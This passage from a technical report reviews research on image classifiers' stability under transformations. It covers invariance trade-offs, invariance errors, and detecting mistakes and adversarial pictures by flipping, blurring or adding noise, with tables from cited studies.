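The linear argument suggests when to expect this trade-off. Suppose the dot is in one corner and the classifier must give the same label after any quarter turn. It has to spread its weight over four corners, so m falls from 1 to 1/√4 = 0.5. If the picture instead has an identical dot in every corner, a quarter turn leaves it unchanged, so the requirement does not reduce m. The argument therefore assumes that the transformation moves the features that separate the classes, and that the classifier averages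 over all the places they could appear.

Singla and colleagues found a case where invariance helped. They trained networks on artificial signals of 2,000 values, either random patterns or regular waves. One class contained odd frequencies and the other even ones. The table shows the average L2 length of the smallest change their attack found.

| Signals and network | 50 signals per class | 100 signals per class | 200 signals per class |
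|---|---|---|---|
| Random patterns, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random patterns, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The shift-invariant network is easier to attack than the fully connected network when the data are random patterns, but harder when they are waves, where the attack needs an alteration two to three times as long. Shifting a random pattern produces a new pattern that the network must also label correctly, whereas shifting a wave adds no new directions to the data, because the result is a combination of a sine and a cosine that were already in its class.

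The waves also show the limits of the linear theorem. Each wave has a total brightness of zero, so no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate the two classes. The convolutional network must have used nonlinear features, and these were harder to attack than those of the fully connected network. Shift invariance alone therefore doesn't imply that a network will be fragile. Singla and colleagues recommend removing only the invariances that a task does not need.

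### More training data

Large datasets contain many natural variations of the same object, so they might provide some of the benefits of augmentation. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their six groups of "attacks" were random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, pasted objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and changes of artistic style.

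These attacks don't use the model's gradients or scores and have no size limit, so the study measures stability, as this report uses the term, more than adversarial robustness. Its attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the alteration, so it leaves out changes from one wrong label to another.

Across the models, the average success rate in per cent followed

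$$\text{success rate}\approx 55.5-3.16\,\log_{10}N,$$

where N is the number of training pictures. The formula gives 36% for 1.2 million pictures and 23% for 22 billion, so an 18,000-fold increase in data goes with a fall of about 13 percentage points. Some of that fall may be due to model size, since models trained on more data also tended to be larger. In a separate fit, a tenfold increase in model size went with a fall of 13.4 points.

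The type of data and training also mattered. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, although the SigLIP models were trained on about 155 times as many pictures. DINOv2's training pictures were more carefully selected, but the models also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on pictures partly covered by coloured masks. This helped with new mask shapes but not with new colours, much as training on one corruption often doesn't help with another.

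An earlier study they cite did use gradient-based attacks, on CIFAR-10 networks trained with large synthetic datasets. Accuracy under attack rose with the size of the dataset and the network but levelled off near 90%, partly because some altered pictures also fooled people.

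## What stability says about a single prediction

A person using a classifier often has a picture and a predicted label, but no true label to check the prediction against. They can still flip or blur the picture and see whether the predicted label changes. If it doesn't, that might be a sign that the prediction is correct, or that nobody has tampered with the picture. Experiments give both ideas some support, but a prediction can be stable even when it is wrong or the picture has been attacked.

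### Stable mistakes

A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly stable and usually wrong, and ordinary classifiers make stable mistakes too. In Mertens and colleagues' tests, AlexNet had an accuracy of 56.6%, and under hue shifts it kept 52.8% of its correct labels and 30.5% of its wrong ones. For a random picture and a random hue shift, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{correct}\mid\text{label unchanged})=\frac{0.566\times0.528}{0.566\times0.528+0.434\times0.305}\approx 69\%.$$

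An unchanged label therefore raises the probability that AlexNet is right from 57% to 69%, and a changed label lowers it to 47%.

Stability can also be the mistake, as when a classifier still answers 6 after someone turns a handwritten 6 upside down.

### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied predictions that stay the same when the content of the picture changes. They built an ImageNet classifier that can be run in reverse. It turns each picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture contains, and uses only 1,000 of them, as the scores for the labels. They combined the 1,000 scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to turn the combination into a picture. The resulting picture looked much like the second one, but the network gave it exactly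 the same probabilities for all 1,000 labels as the first.

The network's error rate on ordinary images was 29.5%, close to those of VGG19 and ResNet18, so low accuracy does not explain the result. A gradient search had much the same effect on ResNet-152, which is not invertible.

These pictures can differ from the original by any amount. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that without a limit on the change, such errors are trivial to find. A tester could replace an 8 with any unaltered digit that the classifier happens to mistake for an 8. They therefore set a limit ε and distinguish two kinds of error. Let x be a picture that the classifier f labels correctly, x* an altered version within the limit, and O the label that people give:

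- sensitivity error: f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x)
- invariance error: f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x) and people still recognize x* as one of the classes

An ordinary adversarial example is a sensitivity error. A prediction-change curve cannot reveal an invariance error, because the prediction has not changed.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. The threshold protects it against most small L-infinity changes. But if someone adds the missing strokes of a 4 to a white 1 on a black background, using grey pixels with a value of 0.4, people see a 4, while the threshold erases the grey strokes and the classifier still predicts 1.

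In another example, a classifier must distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The points have 500 coordinates, and the classifier ignores ten of them. It correctly classifies nearly all random test points. A point on the inner sphere keeps its label wherever it moves on that sphere, so a stability test reveals no problem. But raising only the ten ignored coordinates can move the point to the outer sphere, and the classifier still labels it "inner".

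### The conflict with a fixed limit

Robustness within a fixed limit can force a classifier to make invariance errors. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest alteration that changes the true label of x. If a classifier gives the same label for every alteration up to some ε larger than ε*(x), it must mislabel the picture whose true label has changed. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the classifier may still err on larger alterations that do not change the true label, such as a shift.

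A single limit could prevent both errors only if every change that preserves the label were smaller than every change that alters it. The usual norms do not have this property. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 norm of 19, while random noise with the same norm is imperceptible. They also prove that finding a distance measure with this property is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label each new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

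Tramèr and colleagues tested the conflict on MNIST digits. For each of 100 test digits, they looked for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to resemble it. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, 21% of the automatic alterations succeeded. With a limit of 0.4, 37% of the automatic and 88% of the manual alterations succeeded.

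One tested classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct prediction. On the 100 digits altered automatically at this limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, the match fell to 12%. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the original label even for pictures in which people now read a different digit.

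An ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of the automatic alterations that had changed people's answers at a limit of 0.3, while a network adversarially trained with the same limit agreed on none. That comparison involves only about twenty pictures, but networks trained with a range of limits showed the same trend, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable than the ordinary one. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training improved agreement with people, though not to the ordinary network's level.

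Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features in a dataset that predict the label and survive large alterations but do not define the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well. Training on rotated and shifted digits may make such features less useful.

The limits in these experiments are much larger than the 8/255 that researchers often use for colour pictures, so invariance errors are probably rarer within 8/255. They may still occur at slightly larger limits. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet label.

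### Detecting mistakes by transforming the picture

Correct predictions are still more stable on average, and Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, used this difference to detect errors. They applied five mild transformations:

- a horizontal flip
- a horizontal blur of 3 pixels
- conversion to grey
- an increase in contrast by a factor of 1.3
- gamma correction with a power of 0.85

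For each transformation, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities for the original and transformed pictures, which Laermann and colleagues also used in stability training. They flagged the prediction as a likely error if the divergence exceeded a threshold.

The divergence can distinguish predictions that have the same confidence. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2 for each of two pictures. After a flip, the probability of "cat" is 0.75 for one picture and 0.4 for the other. The divergences are 0.007 and 0.33, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag only the picture whose label changed.

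Bahat and Shakhnarovich scored each detector by the area under its ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong prediction than to a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives results for a classifier that is about 70% accurate on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The learned detector is a small neural network that takes the classifier's five highest scores for the original picture and the scores of the same labels after each transformation.

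| Information used to detect errors | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the predicted label | 0.807 |
| Divergence after conversion to grey | 0.708 |
| Divergence after a flip | 0.809 |
| Learned detector, original picture only | 0.813 |
| Learned detector, original and flip | 0.834 |
| Learned detector, original and all five transformations | 0.846 |

The divergence alone was no better than the classifier's own confidence. Converting images to grey did worst, perhaps because losing colour also disturbs many correct predictions. Combining the transformations with the original scores improved the detector modestly, from 0.813 to 0.846, and less on ImageNet, from 0.866 to 0.875.

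The gain was larger for pictures from classes the classifier had never learned, which it necessarily mislabels. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained classifiers on eight of the ten STL-10 classes and tested them on all ten. The average AUROC for finding unfamiliar or wrongly labelled pictures was 0.716 without the transformations and 0.762 with them.

Flips can still help detect errors when a classifier was trained on flipped images, as many are. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) compared CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with and without flips and found no meaningful difference in how well the method detected errors. The paper's explanation is that augmentation teaches a network to label both the original and the flipped image correctly but does not require its outputs for the two to agree. Stability training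 does require agreement, so it might make errors harder to detect by making wrong predictions more stable too.

Adversarial training may also make the divergence slightly less informative. When classifiers were fine-tuned with an adversarial loss, the AUROC of the divergence fell from 0.814 to 0.801 on STL-10 and from 0.835 to 0.825 on CIFAR-100, while the AUROC of confidence rose by a similar amount. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

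### Adversarial pictures under transformation

Adversarial pictures often lose their effect when someone alters them further. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, measure this with the destruction rate,

$$d=\frac{\text{pictures right at first, wrong after the attack, and right again after the transformation}}{\text{pictures right at first and wrong after the attack}}.$$

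Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 60 of those. After a blur, 45 of the 60 are labeled correctly again, 6 get a new wrong label and 9 keep the label the attack gave them. The destruction rate is 45/60 = 75%. The flip rate is higher, at 51/60 = 85%, because it also counts changes from one wrong label to another.

Kurakin and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed the adversarial effect in up to 80% or 90% of the pictures made by attacks that take many small steps. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed it in fewer than 5% of the pictures from most attacks, and in fewer than 20% from the most fragile attack.

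They also printed adversarial pictures and photographed them with a phone. The table shows the destruction rates for randomly chosen pictures. The targeted attack aims for the label that the classifier rated least likely.

| Attack | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 61% | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Many steps, any wrong label | 72% | 52% | 52% | 40% |
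| Many steps, targeted | 82% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Each experiment used at most 102 pictures, so small differences mean little, but the order of the attacks is the same at every limit. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography easily disturb. High confidence did not protect these patterns, since the destruction rate at 16/255 rose from 72% to 88% when they selected targeted pictures for which the classifier was at least 80% confident in the wrong label.

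A changed label does not by itself show that a picture was attacked. In the same selected set, photography also changed the label of 4% of the unattacked pictures. If one picture in a hundred is adversarial and labels change at the same rates as in this experiment, fewer than one in five of the pictures whose label changes would be adversarial, because unattacked pictures are so much more common. An unchanged label would reduce the probability of an attack from 1% to about 0.1%.

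This evidence depends heavily on the attack. With the fast gradient sign method at 16/255, an unchanged label would not be reassuring, because only 5% of the selected adversarial pictures regained their correct label, while 18% of the unattacked pictures lost theirs.

Bahat and colleagues' divergence is a more sensitive test because it uses all the probabilities. On ImageNet, the divergence after a flip detected adversarial pictures with an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for the classifier's ordinary mistakes. A 5% zoom worked about as well. On CIFAR-10, when the attack aimed for higher confidence in the wrong label, detection by confidence fell to chance or below, but the divergence still detected the attack. The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector.

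### Persistence

*Persistent Classification* compares natural and adversarial pictures by the amount of noise their labels withstand. A picture x is (γ, σ)-stable if

$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\sigma z)=f(x)\big)\ge\gamma,$$

where z is a list of independent standard normal values. Its γ-persistence is the largest noise level σ* such that the picture is (γ, σ)-stable at every σ below σ*.

The probability in this definition is 1 − C_x(σ), so persistence is the intensity at which the picture's own prediction-change curve first reaches 1 − γ. *Persistent Classification* mostly uses γ = 0.7, for which this is a flip rate of 30%. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance m, then

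$$\sigma^*=\frac{m}{\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)},$$

or about 1.9m for γ = 0.7. A thin spike of errors near the picture would greatly reduce m but hardly affect σ*.

*Persistent Classification* estimates persistence by starting with one noise level at which the picture is stable and another at which it is not. It then repeatedly tests a level between them and narrows the range. If the curve crosses 30% more than once, this search can return a later crossing than the one the definition requires.

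The table shows the average 0.7-persistence of natural and adversarial MNIST digits for four networks.

| Network | Accuracy | Natural digits | Adversarial digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, strong penalty on large weights | 86.9% | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| One layer, weak penalty | 92.1% | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 97.3% | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 99.0% | 0.78 | 0.08 |

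For the convolutional network, adversarial digits withstand only about a tenth as much noise as natural ones. For the one-layer networks, adversarial digits are often more stable than natural ones, because these networks are hard to attack and a successful attack has to change the digit a great deal. So not all adversarial pictures have low persistence.

*Persistent Classification* attacked ImageNet pictures of goldfinches. The adversarial pictures had about a third of the persistence of the natural ones for AlexNet and less than a tenth for VGG16. In one example, an attack made VGG16 label a goldfinch "indigo bunting", another bird. As the noise grew, this label disappeared much sooner than "goldfinch" did for the original picture. VGG16 then labeled the adversarial picture "goldfinch" for a while before other labels replaced it.

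An attack often stops just past the boundary, and this closeness alone would make an adversarial picture less persistent. But if the boundary were flat, persistence would be the same at equal distances on either side of it. Along the straight line from a goldfinch picture to its adversarial version, persistence instead dropped sharply at the boundary and stayed low. *Persistent Classification* infers that the boundary curves so that noise carries a picture out of the adversarial region more easily than into it.

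### Flip scores in a recent detector

*AEGIS* uses the flip rate of a single picture, which it calls the FlipScore, as one of several signs of an attack. It makes ten altered versions of the picture with random flips, small geometric distortions, brightness changes, motion blur, JPEG compression and masks that cover part of it. Ten versions give only a rough estimate of the flip rate. An unattacked picture with a true flip rate of 10% will show three or more changed labels about 7% of the time.

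*AEGIS* combines the FlipScore with the disagreement with the majority label, the uncertainty of the predictions, and two measures of how much the outputs of the network's layers vary. A separate network also looks for visual signs of an attack. The main test used 10,000 unaltered pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, and 10,000 adversarial pictures of each of five types:

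| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.961 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.942 |
| Visible patch | 0.910 |
| Change of texture, material or context | 0.894 |
| Rotation, shift or other geometric change | 0.883 |

The AUROC was 0.865 for attacks that combined projected gradient descent with geometric changes and were absent from training. Removing all five measures of instability lowered the overall AUROC from 0.921 to 0.887, but *AEGIS* does not report how much the FlipScore alone contributes. The description of the training is puzzling because the final classifier sorts pictures into unaltered ones and five types of attack, yet *AEGIS* states that the classifier learned only from unaltered pictures.

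Attackers can design adversarial pictures to withstand such transformations. In 2017, OpenAI produced some that kept their wrong label when rotated, shifted, rescaled or covered in noise, although a zoom of just 1.002 had made an ordinary adversarial picture lose its wrong label. *AEGIS* reports no test against an attacker who knows about the detector, so its results apply only to attacks that don't try to keep the FlipScore low.
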